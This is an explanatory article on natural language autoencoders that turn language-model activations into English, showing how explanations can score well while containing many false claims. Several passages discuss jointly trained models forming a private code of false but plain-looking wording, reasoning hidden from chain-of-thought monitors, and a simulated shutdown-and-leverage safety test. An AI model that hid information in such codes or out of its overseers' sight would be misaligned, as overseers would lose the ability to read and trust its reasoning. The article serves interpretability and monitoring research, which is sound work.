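# Why informative explanations can still contain many false claims

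## What explanations are scored on, and why truth is a separate question

A language model computes its output in billions of arithmetic steps, and a person learns almost nothing by looking at the numbers. Researchers therefore use language models to write explanations in words, such as the reasons for a decision or a description of what some part of the network responds to. They usually judge an explanation by whether a person or a second program can use it to work out the thing it explains without being shown that thing. An explanation can do well on this kind of test even when many of its statements are false.

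In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for translating a language model's internal states into English. They applied it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 while the model processed a passage about Korean historical records. The explanation stayed on topic but included the false claim that the passage refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty. A passage on Korean records might well have cited that work, but this one did not.

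A *claim*, here, is one statement in an explanation that a checker can judge true or false on its own. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, print a longer specimen, from the same method applied to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their source text gives advice on strength training and breaks off in the middle of a word, at "a manual exer". According to the explanation, the text is marketing for exercise equipment and concerns programmes for elderly and disabled people. The explanation also contains, in quotation marks, a sentence about lower body strength that appears nowhere in the source. It ends with the correct observation that the last fragment is "exer". Suppose a checker takes four claims from this: that the text is about exercise, that it concerns the elderly, that it contains the quoted sentence, and that it stops at "exer". Two of the four are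 right. *Claim accuracy* is the share of an explanation's claims that are true, so on this rough division it is one half. (A finer division would give another figure, which is one reason why such figures need care.)

Researchers use the term *confabulation* for fluent, specific claims that the source text contradicts or does not support. The difference between contradiction and lack of support matters when counting these claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source sentence says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives his "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis. The source contradicts that claim, whereas the strength-training text just doesn't mention the elderly. Lek and colleagues use separate verdicts for the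 two cases and count both as confabulation.

*Sufficiency* is a property of the explanation as a whole. An explanation is sufficient if a given reader or decoder can recover from it the thing explained, whether that is an answer, a label or an internal state. A text that is sufficient for one decoder may be useless to another. A false description can also be sufficient. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, a party guest asks about "the man drinking a martini", and the question picks out the right man even if his glass holds water. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction for explanations of a model's internals in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a sentence may identify an internal state yet wrongly describe what the state does. Their concern is *faithfulness*, the truth of what an explanation says about how the model reached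 its output or about what its internal state does.

### What a claim can be about

These explanations make claims about the input text, the world, and the model's own processing, and whether a claim is true depends on which of these it is about. The claim about the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is about the text, and it is false because the passage does not mention the annals, even though they exist. Conversely, if a passage gives the wrong year for a battle, an explanation that says the passage gives that year is true of the text, even though the year is wrong. A checker has to decide which kind of claim to test before starting.

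Claims about the text are the easiest to check, because a reader can compare them with the text itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, shows an explanation of a rhyming couplet which claims that the context contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". The phrase does not appear there. Claims about the model's processing are harder to check. In one of Anthropic's simulated safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer intends to shut it down and also learns something compromising about him. An explanation of the model's internal state during this test contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." We cannot tell from the transcript whether the model represented any such thing. Zhang and Turner call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true", because "true" might suggest that the claim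 matches the underlying computation, and they had nothing to check that against.

Researchers can check some claims about processing by running the model again. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a model 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first thirty and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. Reading the prompt shows that the square marked the correct option thirty times, but not whether it caused the final error, which depends on what the model would have answered without it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, uses a similar rerun and separates "transcript-level" from "processing-level" truths. An explanation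 can report the squares correctly, which is a transcript-level truth, and still be unfaithful about their effect.

### Four kinds of explanation and their usual scores

A *rationale* is a text offered as the reason for a prediction. In the older form a person or a program selects it from the input, like a highlighted passage. The usual question about a selected rationale is whether a classifier can still predict the label when it receives only the selected words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) puts the condition strictly: the probabilities of the labels given the rationale must equal the probabilities given the whole input. The whole input satisfies this trivially, so the paper adds a requirement that the selection be short and continuous. In practice researchers measure how far a rationale falls short. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*,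 use the common formula

sufficiency score = p(label | whole text) − p(label | rationale alone)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the label. The sign is a trap for the newcomer. A score of zero means that the rationale alone is enough, and a higher score means that the remaining words were doing some of the work. The score can also be negative. In one film review from their data, the words "the greatest family-oriented" by themselves give the model more confidence in a positive verdict than the full sentence does.

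A selected rationale consists of words from the input, so it can hardly misreport them, but the unstated claim that the model relied on those words may be false. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark with rationales marked by human annotators, treats sufficiency as part of what a rationale is, but has separate measures for whether a model's rationales informed its predictions. One of these, comprehensiveness, measures how much the prediction changes when the rationale is removed. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend on the properties of the underlying model, not just on the words.

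A freely written rationale can describe a shadow on the wrong lung and still lead the reader to the right diagnosis. Such texts are usually scored on *simulatability*, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. *WeNLEX* (2026), a study of chest X-ray classification, uses another model, CheXagent, in place of a human observer. CheXagent receives the explanation, with or without the image, and must answer whether a given label is present. An explanation that only named the label would probably do well on this test. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) built a baseline that explains each class with a "concept" that is the class itself, to see how far such a score can reward this kind of leakage.

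A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. When developers train models on problems with checkable solutions, such as math problems, they commonly compute the reward from the final answer, so a mistake in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward if the answer is right. Researchers also score chains of thought the way they score rationales. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model predicts how a target model will answer an altered version of a question, with and without the target's explanation of its original answer. The explanation's score is the judge's gain in accuracy from seeing it.

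Chains of thought differ from the other three kinds of explanation because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so the chain is part of the process that people take it to describe. Denamganaï contrasts them with explanations of internal states, which a separate model writes afterward and which never influence the model they describe. Developers therefore read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing, and for this purpose faithfulness matters more than the final answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic and others have grown more concerned about this use, because more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in its written reasoning.

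A *feature label* is a short description of what activates a neuron or a learned direction in a model. A neuron is a single unit of the network. A direction is a weighted combination of many numbers in the network's internal state. Researchers often find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an internal state from a few components at a time. To label a component, a person or a language model reads the passages where it is most active and writes down what they have in common, such as "references to Texas". The label's score measures how well a judge can use it to predict where the component will be active in new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes two well-established versions of this test. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that activate the neuron. In simulation, it estimates how strongly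 the neuron responds.

Šekrst and Geld note that a predictive test cannot distinguish a label that describes what a direction does from one that describes something merely correlated with it. A label may also correctly describe when a neuron is active but leave out what the neuron contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" to the model's output when the prompt is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John.

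The explanation of the Korean passage is of the fourth kind, a plain-text description of a model's activations. An *activation* is the list of numbers, usually several thousand, that a language model computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word). A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, is a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other turns the text back into an activation. It is scored on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

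### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a narrower form. In an NLA, that form is a few short paragraphs of English. The version described here is by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and most of the later work builds on it. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related design at about the same time.

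The method starts with a target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to understand. They keep this model fixed throughout. They run text through it, choose one layer (about two thirds of the way up for the Claude models), and record the activation *h* at some token. They scale every activation to length one, which keeps its direction but discards its magnitude, so an NLA cannot be scored on how large an activation was.

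The *verbalizer* is the half of the NLA that writes the explanation. It is a full copy of the target model with a fixed prompt, which casts it as an AI researcher investigating a vector and instructs it to describe the vector's content in four or five snippets of text. The prompt contains a placeholder token. A language model ordinarily converts each token into a vector, its embedding, before the first layer, but here the researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation *h*, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer therefore processes the activation as though it were a word in the prompt. It then generates an explanation *z* one token at a time, with some randomness, so the same activation can yield different explanations. Each is hundreds of tokens long.

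The *reconstructor*, which predicts the activation from the explanation, is also a copy of the target model, but cut off after the layer that *h* came from. The researchers put *z* into a second fixed prompt, run it through the shortened model, and take the activation at the prompt's last token. Because this activation comes from processing a description rather than the original text, a learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a fixed vector) converts it into a prediction of *h*, called the reconstruction, ĥ.

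The error is the squared distance ‖*h* − ĥ‖²: subtract the two lists of numbers entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. Since a raw distance means little by itself, researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of always guessing h̄, regardless of the explanation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. For example, if the constant guess had an average error of 0.8 and the NLA had one of 0.2, the FVE would be 0.75. Both errors are computed by comparing vectors, so the claims in *z* affect the FVE only through the vector the reconstructor produces from them.

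Training has two stages, the first of which is a *warm start*. If the verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never been given an activation from a deep layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut text snippets off at random points, record the activation at the last token of each, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the truncated text. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

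These summaries are unusual training data. The prompt instructs Claude to name the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting the next words, and to concentrate on what that model must be "thinking about", rather than simply summarize the text. But Claude receives only the snippet, never the activation, so its answers are guesses about the model's internal state. Zhang and Turner observe that in practice these answers are descriptions of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and that it introduces unknown biases into the explanations. The warm start also gives the explanations their format of short paragraphs with topic headings, which lasts through the rest of training.

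In the second stage the summaries disappear and the two halves train together. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write a group of explanations for each.
2. Run the explanations through the reconstructor and adjust it by one step of ordinary regression, so that its predictions move closer to the true activations.
3. Adjust the verbalizer by one step of reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls.

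In practice, steps 2 and 3 happen at the same time. The two halves need different training methods because the reconstructor's output changes smoothly with its parameters, so calculus gives the direction of improvement. The verbalizer's parameters affect the error only by changing which words it is likely to produce, so it has to learn by trial. For the openly released NLAs, an algorithm called GRPO compares the explanations within each group and makes those with better rewards more probable. The verbalizer's basic reward is −‖*h* − ĥ‖², although in practice Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the error, which they do not consider strictly necessary.

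They also subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the explanations fluent. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's current distribution over words and the one it had after the warm start, a standard measure of how far the first has moved from the second. Reducing the error therefore raises the reward, but drifting from the initial way of writing lowers it. A false sentence in the style of the warm start need not incur a larger penalty than a true one.

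Reconstruction error and drift together make up the verbalizer's *training signal*, the quantity that training raises or lowers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires an explanation to be readable by humans, "or even to bear any semantic relation to the content" of the activation. They credit the warm start and the penalty with keeping the text interpretable. They name two ways an NLA might in principle score well without describing anything. The verbalizer might copy out the input text, though a long input would not fit in an explanation of limited length. The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a *private code*, false wording that jointly trained models use to pass information to each other. For example, if the verbalizer came to mention a king whenever the source was a court chronicle, the reconstructor could learn to treat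 "king" as a sign for court chronicles, and the reconstruction would be no worse when the source mentioned no king.

A false claim may therefore affect the reconstruction or have no effect on it. A *grounded claim* is one that changes the reconstruction when it is altered, whether or not it is true. To test whether the reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* was grounded, a researcher would replace the title with another, run both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor and compare the two vectors. The comparison would show whether the reconstructor was using the title, but not whether the passage contained it. During the second stage of training, neither half of the NLA receives the passage.

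## The mathematical case that recovering information does not require true claims

Suppose a detective asks a witness whether each of several events, such as a van stopping outside a shop, happened on Monday or Tuesday. If the witness always swaps the two days, every answer is false and claim accuracy is zero, but a detective who knows about the habit can swap the days back and recover the correct day for every event. If the witness instead answers "Monday" to every question, and the events were split evenly between the two days, claim accuracy is one half, but the detective learns nothing from the answers. To recover the facts, the detective needs different facts to produce different answers and needs to know which answers go with which facts, but the answers don't have to be true.

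Denamganaï connects this idea to the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis. In these games, a speaker sees the state of the world and sends a signal, a listener acts on the signal, and both succeed if the action fits the state. A signal means whatever the two players have come to use it for. NLA training has the same structure, with the verbalizer as the speaker and the reconstructor as the listener.

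### Relabelling the explanations

Denamganaï uses this structure to prove that a reconstruction score cannot show whether the words in an explanation have their ordinary meanings. The proof starts with a *relabelling* σ, a one-to-one rewriting of all the texts that the verbalizer could write. No two texts become the same text, so an inverse, σ⁻¹, can undo the rewriting. Swapping "Monday" and "Tuesday" wherever they occur is a relabelling, and so is a scramble that replaces every explanation with an unrelated one.

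Now change both halves of the NLA. Whenever the old verbalizer would have written *z*, the new one writes σ(*z*). The new reconstructor first applies σ⁻¹ to the text it receives and then does what the old one did. With AR standing for the old reconstructor, the new pair's reconstruction is

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = AR(*z*)

which is also the old pair's reconstruction. The equation holds for every explanation, so it doesn't matter that the verbalizer writes with some randomness. Any score that depends only on the activations and their reconstructions keeps its value, and that includes the squared error and the FVE. But someone who reads the explanations as ordinary English now reads different claims. If the old explanations were right about every Monday and Tuesday, the new ones are wrong about all of them, at exactly the same FVE.

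Denamganaï also considers a relabelling picked at random from all possible ones. The explanation then becomes a random text, and a person who reads it literally does no better, on average, than with a text unrelated to the activation. The new reconstructor still recovers as much as the old one.

A companion result concerns the reader. Suppose that a reader M receives an explanation and ranks several accounts of the activation, one of which is true. Denamganaï's score for M, written J with M as a subscript, is the share of false accounts that M ranks below the true one. Then

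J<sub>M</sub>(relabelled verbalizer) = J<sub>M∘σ</sub>(original verbalizer)

where M∘σ is a reader who receives the original text *z* but treats it as M would treat σ(*z*). Both readers end up judging the accounts against σ(*z*), so they rank them identically. In the same way, a detective who takes the day-swapping witness literally makes the same mistakes as one who hears an honest witness but always mixes up the two days. What a reader recovers therefore depends on whether the writer and the reader use words in the same way. The reader's score stays the same under every relabelling only if it doesn't depend on what the words mean, as with a reader who ignores the explanation altogether. Since every relabelling has the same FVE but readers' scores can differ, no FVE, however high, guarantees that a person will learn anything from the explanations.

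These results do not settle what training does in practice. Denamganaï points out that they compare relabellings of a single NLA, and that among the NLAs training produces, better reconstruction may still go together with better readability. The reconstructor in the proof also has to undo the relabelling. A language model could easily learn to swap two words back, but undoing an arbitrary scramble of all possible explanations would require a lookup table larger than any network could hold, so only fairly simple relabellings are a threat in practice.

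The penalty for drifting from the warm start is a further obstacle because it depends on which words the verbalizer uses. If the warm-started verbalizer gave "Monday" a probability near 1, switching to "Tuesday" incurs a large penalty, even if "Tuesday" is correct. If it split its probability about evenly between two names, the penalty for either name is small.

The proof also requires the reader to change along with the writer. The judge in the chest X-ray study was CheXagent, an existing model that stayed fixed, so it could not be relabeled along with the writer. Other arguments that recovery does not require truth do apply to fixed readers, including readers that interpret every word literally.

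### When a false detail beats a true generality

For two vectors of length one, the squared error depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖*h* − ĥ‖² = ‖*h*‖² + ‖ĥ‖² − 2(*h* · ĥ) = 2 − 2 cos θ

The error is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they are opposite. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the range of its reward as −4 to 0, the negative of the error's range.

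Suppose an activation comes from a passage about King Jungjong of the Joseon dynasty. The explanations and angles below are invented to show how the scoring works.

| Explanation | True of the passage? | Angle from the activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A text about the past" | Yes | 40° | 0.47 |
| "A passage about King Sejong of Joseon" | No | 15° | 0.07 |
| "A passage about King Jungjong of Joseon" | Yes | 10° | 0.03 |

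The explanation with the wrong king has less than a sixth of the error of the vague one. If a constant guess had an average error of 0.8, as in the earlier FVE example, errors of this size would mean an FVE of roughly 0.9 for false explanations like the one about Sejong and 0.4 for true ones like the vague phrase. The wrong name has the lower error because it still conveys the correct country, dynasty, kind of text and rank, and is wrong only about which king. The vague phrase is true, but it also fits an enormous number of other activations.

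Denamganaï measures informativeness as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations that a statement is true of. In base 2, a statement that is true of half of all activations has one bit of informativeness, and a statement true of one in a thousand has about ten. "The model is processing text" is true of all activations, so it scores zero. Empty statements like this would easily score well under a reward for truth alone. Reconstruction, by contrast, rewards informative text even when part of it is false.

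In the table the right name still does better than the wrong one, but training can remove the error only if the activation shows which king the passage is about. Suppose it shows only that the passage concerns one of ten Joseon kings, all equally likely, and the verbalizer names one of the ten at random. The name is then false nine times out of ten. Under squared error, the best reconstruction for a given text is the average of the activations for which the verbalizer writes that text. According to Lek and colleagues, this kind of reconstruction depends only on that average. Here every name goes with the same mixture of activations, so the best reconstructor returns the same vector for all ten names, and it would return that vector for "a Joseon king" as well. The true phrase and the usually false guess therefore earn the same reward.

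When two wordings earn the same reward, the warm start probably determines which one the verbalizer uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude write the warm-start summaries using a prompt that includes the instruction "Be specific and precise". That was reasonable advice for Claude, which could see the text. But a verbalizer that learns the same style has only the activation, so it will sometimes have to supply a specific detail that the activation doesn't contain.

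Other false claims do not raise the reconstruction error because the reconstructor ignores them. Dingeto (2026) observes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that the reconstruction objective scores versions of a claim equally if they lead to the same reconstruction. Suppose the explanation about King Sejong also states that the passage quotes an envoy from China. If the reconstructor returns the same vector with or without that sentence, the error stays at 0.07 whether or not the claim is true. Dingeto therefore asks separately whether a claim is grounded and whether it is true. The claim about the envoy is ungrounded, while the name of the wrong king is grounded but false. Wording of this kind can also become a private code, which Dingeto observed in NLAs trained on synthetic data.

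Longer explanations are more likely to contain an error. If an explanation makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For an even chance of no errors, each claim would need about a 93% chance of being true. Ten claims is a realistic number, since Denamganaï had a language model split up the explanations from an NLA for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and counted an average of 12.4 short concepts per explanation. Real claims are not independent, because a verbalizer that mistakes the topic will get several things wrong at once, so error-free explanations are probably somewhat more common than this calculation suggests.

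The reward is one number for the whole text, so a good score makes every claim in it more likely to appear again, including the false ones. Over many rounds, the effect on an ignored claim should roughly cancel out, because the claim will appear in both good and bad explanations. Training therefore doesn't remove the claim, though it doesn't lastingly reinforce it.

### Identifying a state without saying what it does

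The invented claims about kings and envoys concern the text, but Šekrst and Geld worry more about claims that concern the model's processing. They divide a description of an internal state into an identifying part, which picks the state out from others, and a characterizing part, which describes what the state does. In their example, an explanation identifies a state as one that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and characterizes it as the model deciding to soften bad news.

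If the list alone gives the reconstructor everything it needs, someone could delete the remark about bad news, or replace it with the false remark that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would hardly change. If the new remark does shift the reconstruction, the score changes according to the distance and direction of the shift. A false remark that leaves the vector in the same region scores as well as a true one. Šekrst and Geld relate this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a belief must be sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false. A belief about a model's processing that rests on the reconstruction score fails this test, since the score could have been just as high had the remark been false.

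They contrast this with a test by intervention. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced a path from a feature for Texas to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played some other role, the model would probably have given a different answer, so the experiment could have refuted the explanation.

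That internal state could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or as "the Lone Star State". Both phrases identify Texas as the active concept, but only the first also indicates why it is active, because the model got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only what the two phrases have in common and would therefore give both the same score. They acknowledge that this is an idealization, since a real activation at that point contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would not produce identical vectors.

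Unlike the example of the wrong king, the Texas example contains no false description. It shows that even a true and sufficient description can fail to explain. The bad-news example goes further because the score could stay the same after someone replaced a true account of the processing with a false one.

Šekrst and Geld answer an objection to this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in explanations of a model's state, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model's behaviour changed in the expected direction, so the words seem to have described something the model was using. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word selects a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces a vector in that region. The evidence that the state plays the role the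 word suggests came from steering the model and observing its behaviour, and the reconstruction score alone would not have provided it. Šekrst and Geld recommend that NLA reports put identifying and characterizing statements in separate fields, and mark the characterizing ones as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervention.

I would not draw the line between the two parts too sharply, though.

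If a state that softens bad news has a different activation from one that only registers it, a remark about softening also helps identify the state. The reconstructor could then use the remark, if it had learned in training which remarks go with which activations.

### What pulls explanations towards the truth

The reconstructor is a language model that has already learned from plain English summaries before joint training begins, so it turns "Monday" into a vector related to Monday. If only the verbalizer began swapping the names of days, the reconstruction would get worse and the reward would fall. The two would have to change their convention together, but each adjusts in small steps to the current version of the other, so a convention that already works is hard to change.

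In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. They have not seen this happen with the warm start, although they think enough training would probably cause it eventually. They also found that the FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, so the reconstructor was not relying on peculiarities of wording. But paraphrasing and translation preserve the content of a claim such as "the van came on Tuesday", so a code that consists of false claims in plain English would pass this test.

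The protection also covers only the distinctions that the reconstructor already makes. If it has not yet learned to use a detail, no working convention exists for that detail, and any wording that happens to vary with the activation can become the convention.

A length limit discourages claims that don't help reconstruction. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start explanation, and the verbalizer reliably reproduced it after the warm start. Joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, 12% of the run. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor distinguish between them, so the verbalizer did better by using those tokens for words that vary.

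The same pressure applies to true claims that don't help reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations mentioned a plausible technique when a model solved a math problem without writing out any steps, and whether they helped to date old prose. On both tests, the explanations improved early in training and then got worse, while the reconstruction reward kept improving. They suggest that details more useful to the reconstructor may have replaced details useful to a human auditor. A length limit also doesn't remove a false claim that varies with the input. In another experiment, almost all the claims made by Zhang and Turner's verbalizer were false, but the NLA still reconstructed activations nearly as well as their standard one.

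True claims also have an advantage because they are often the closest to the activation. In the table of kings, the right name had the smallest error of the three. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from real explanations, deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but attribute it to proximity, since false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated false claims. On their reading, true claims score better only to the extent that they happen to lie nearest to the activation.

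Ordinary language-model training offers a loose parallel. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov then measured how each model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the incorrect ones that the problem generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size tested gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being shorter.

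A model can learn a consistent falsehood, like the day-swapping witness's habit, and in this experiment training did not filter it out. The pattern has exceptions. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors, and models did prefer the correct solutions to one false rule of a different design. Krestnikov wanted to show that models prefer the truth when it is easier to compress, but the two experiments designed for this turned out to measure something else.

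### When truth and reconstruction would coincide

These arguments make it possible to state when the best-scoring explanation would contain only true claims. Three conditions would be enough:

1. The reconstructor and the human reader understand the words in the same way.
2. Where the activation settles a claim, the true version brings the reconstruction closer to the activation than any false version does, and closer than leaving the claim out.
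3. Where the activation does not settle a claim, leaving it out scores better than guessing.

Shared understanding rules out relabellings. One way to check for it is to score the explanations with a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer, as Dingeto does, because that reconstructor can't have learned any private conventions between the verbalizer and its training partner.

The split between settled and unsettled claims reflects a limit on what any explanation can contain. Let Y be the answer to some yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether it names Jungjong, and let I(Y; X) be the information that X carries about Y. Denamganaï proves that

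I(Y; explanation) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; text)

The verbalizer receives only the activation, which is computed from the text, so each step can lose information about the text but cannot add any. If the activation is the same whether the text names Sejong or another king, no amount of training will enable the verbalizer to report the right king except by luck.

The best the verbalizer could do then is leave the name out, but the example of the ten kings showed that a guess can score exactly as well as the accurate phrase "a Joseon king". A length limit might break the tie if the guess takes up space that the verbalizer could use for something helpful. A direct penalty for false claims would also break it, but that adds a term to the reconstruction objective.

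For claims that the activation does settle, much depends on how strongly the reconstructor responds to a small change of wording. Denamganaï offers a bound on this, as part of a conjecture. Take a reader that ranks accounts by how close the reconstructor maps them to the activation, and false accounts that differ from the true one in at most a share *w* of their words. Suppose that the reconstruction turns through an angle of at most *L* per unit of change in the wording, and that the differences between scores contain Gaussian noise of size *s*. Then

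chance of ranking the true account above a false one ≤ ½ + C*Lw* / (*s*√(2π))

where C is a constant. If the two accounts differ in one word out of twenty, *w* is 0.05, and the reader will do little better than a coin toss unless *L* is large compared with the noise. A sentence with the wrong king is almost the same string as a sentence with the right one. A reconstructor that treats similar strings similarly will hardly separate them, although it may easily separate both from a sentence about strength training.

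Denamganaï does not think this failure is inevitable. The strongest version of the conjecture is that, for natural kinds of data, almost no optimal NLA separates true accounts from false ones. Denamganaï calls this version "likely false as stated" because truth and reconstruction could go together in some data.

The conditions are hardest to meet for claims about the model's processing. States with different roles would need different activations, and the reconstructor would need to have learned which role description goes with which activation. Neither stage of training can reliably teach the reconstructor this, because neither compares the descriptions with what the model was doing.

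## Checking the claims in explanations of activations

An NLA can score well while writing false claims, and several groups have counted how many it writes in practice. They use a language model, called the judge, to divide each explanation into claims and compare each claim with the text the target model was reading when the researchers recorded the activation.

### Themes, names and details in Claude Opus 4.6

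Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such a count for their Opus 4.6 NLA, using passages like those that language models first learn from. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Haiku picked out the claims that could be checked against the passage, decided whether each was true, and graded how specific it was, from theme to entity to detail. A claim about the theme might be that the passage concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty, a claim about an entity that it mentions a Korean figure named Jungjong, and a claim about a detail that it contains a certain quotation.

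Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details. A reader who believes a name or a quotation in an explanation will therefore be wrong about three times in four. Most of the false claims were at least related to the passage, like the one about the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

We would expect this pattern if activations usually determine the topic but often don't determine the name, as in the example of the ten kings. But a verbalizer that learned only the topic and guessed everything else would produce much the same pattern, because a guessed theme is more likely to be right than a guessed name. So we can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the detail was in the activation.

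Quotations deserve particular suspicion because invented ones look identical to real ones. Some explanations copy sentences from the passage word for word, but others put quotation marks around sentences that the verbalizer made up. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's (2026) study of the openly released NLAs, which found that their explanations rely heavily on invented quotations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for a way for readers to assess claims without a judge. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim made at the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more often true. Neighbouring activations come from almost the same text, so a claim that the text determines should recur, while a random guess will vary. For example, if the verbalizer picks one of ten kings at random, two explanations will name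 the same king only one time in ten.

Recurrence is weaker evidence than this suggests. Themes are more often true than details and probably recur more, so some of the effect may come from specificity. A claim can also recur because the verbalizer habitually produces it. If it wrote "Sejong" whenever it detected the Joseon dynasty, the name would appear at all ten tokens whether or not the passage mentioned him. Still, the rule has worked in at least one investigation. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

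### Mostly false and still usable

Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the explanation and the source text up to the point where the activation came from. It gives each claim one of three verdicts:

- *supported*, if the source states the claim or reasonably implies it;
- *contradicted*, if the source contains something incompatible with it;
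- *unsupported*, if the source does neither.

To mark a claim as supported or contradicted, the judge must quote the exact words in the source that support or contradict it. It excludes predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation from the count. Lek and colleagues call the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported "assertion risk", which equals one minus claim accuracy. They also report the share of the explanation's tokens inside such claims, which depends less on how finely the judge divides the text.

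The sources were 1,344 texts from twelve classification tasks, with questions about features such as topic, sentiment, tense or language. Lek and colleagues measured how useful the explanations were by giving DeepSeek each explanation without its source and having it answer the question. In a separate test on 500 other documents, DeepSeek had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates.

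| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Tokens inside such claims | Classification questions answered correctly | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

Fewer than a quarter of the claims from the best of these NLAs are correct, yet a reader given only the explanation answers about four in five questions correctly. The classification questions had between two and fourteen options, so guessing would have been far less accurate on most of them. Guessing would have picked the right continuation one time in ten.

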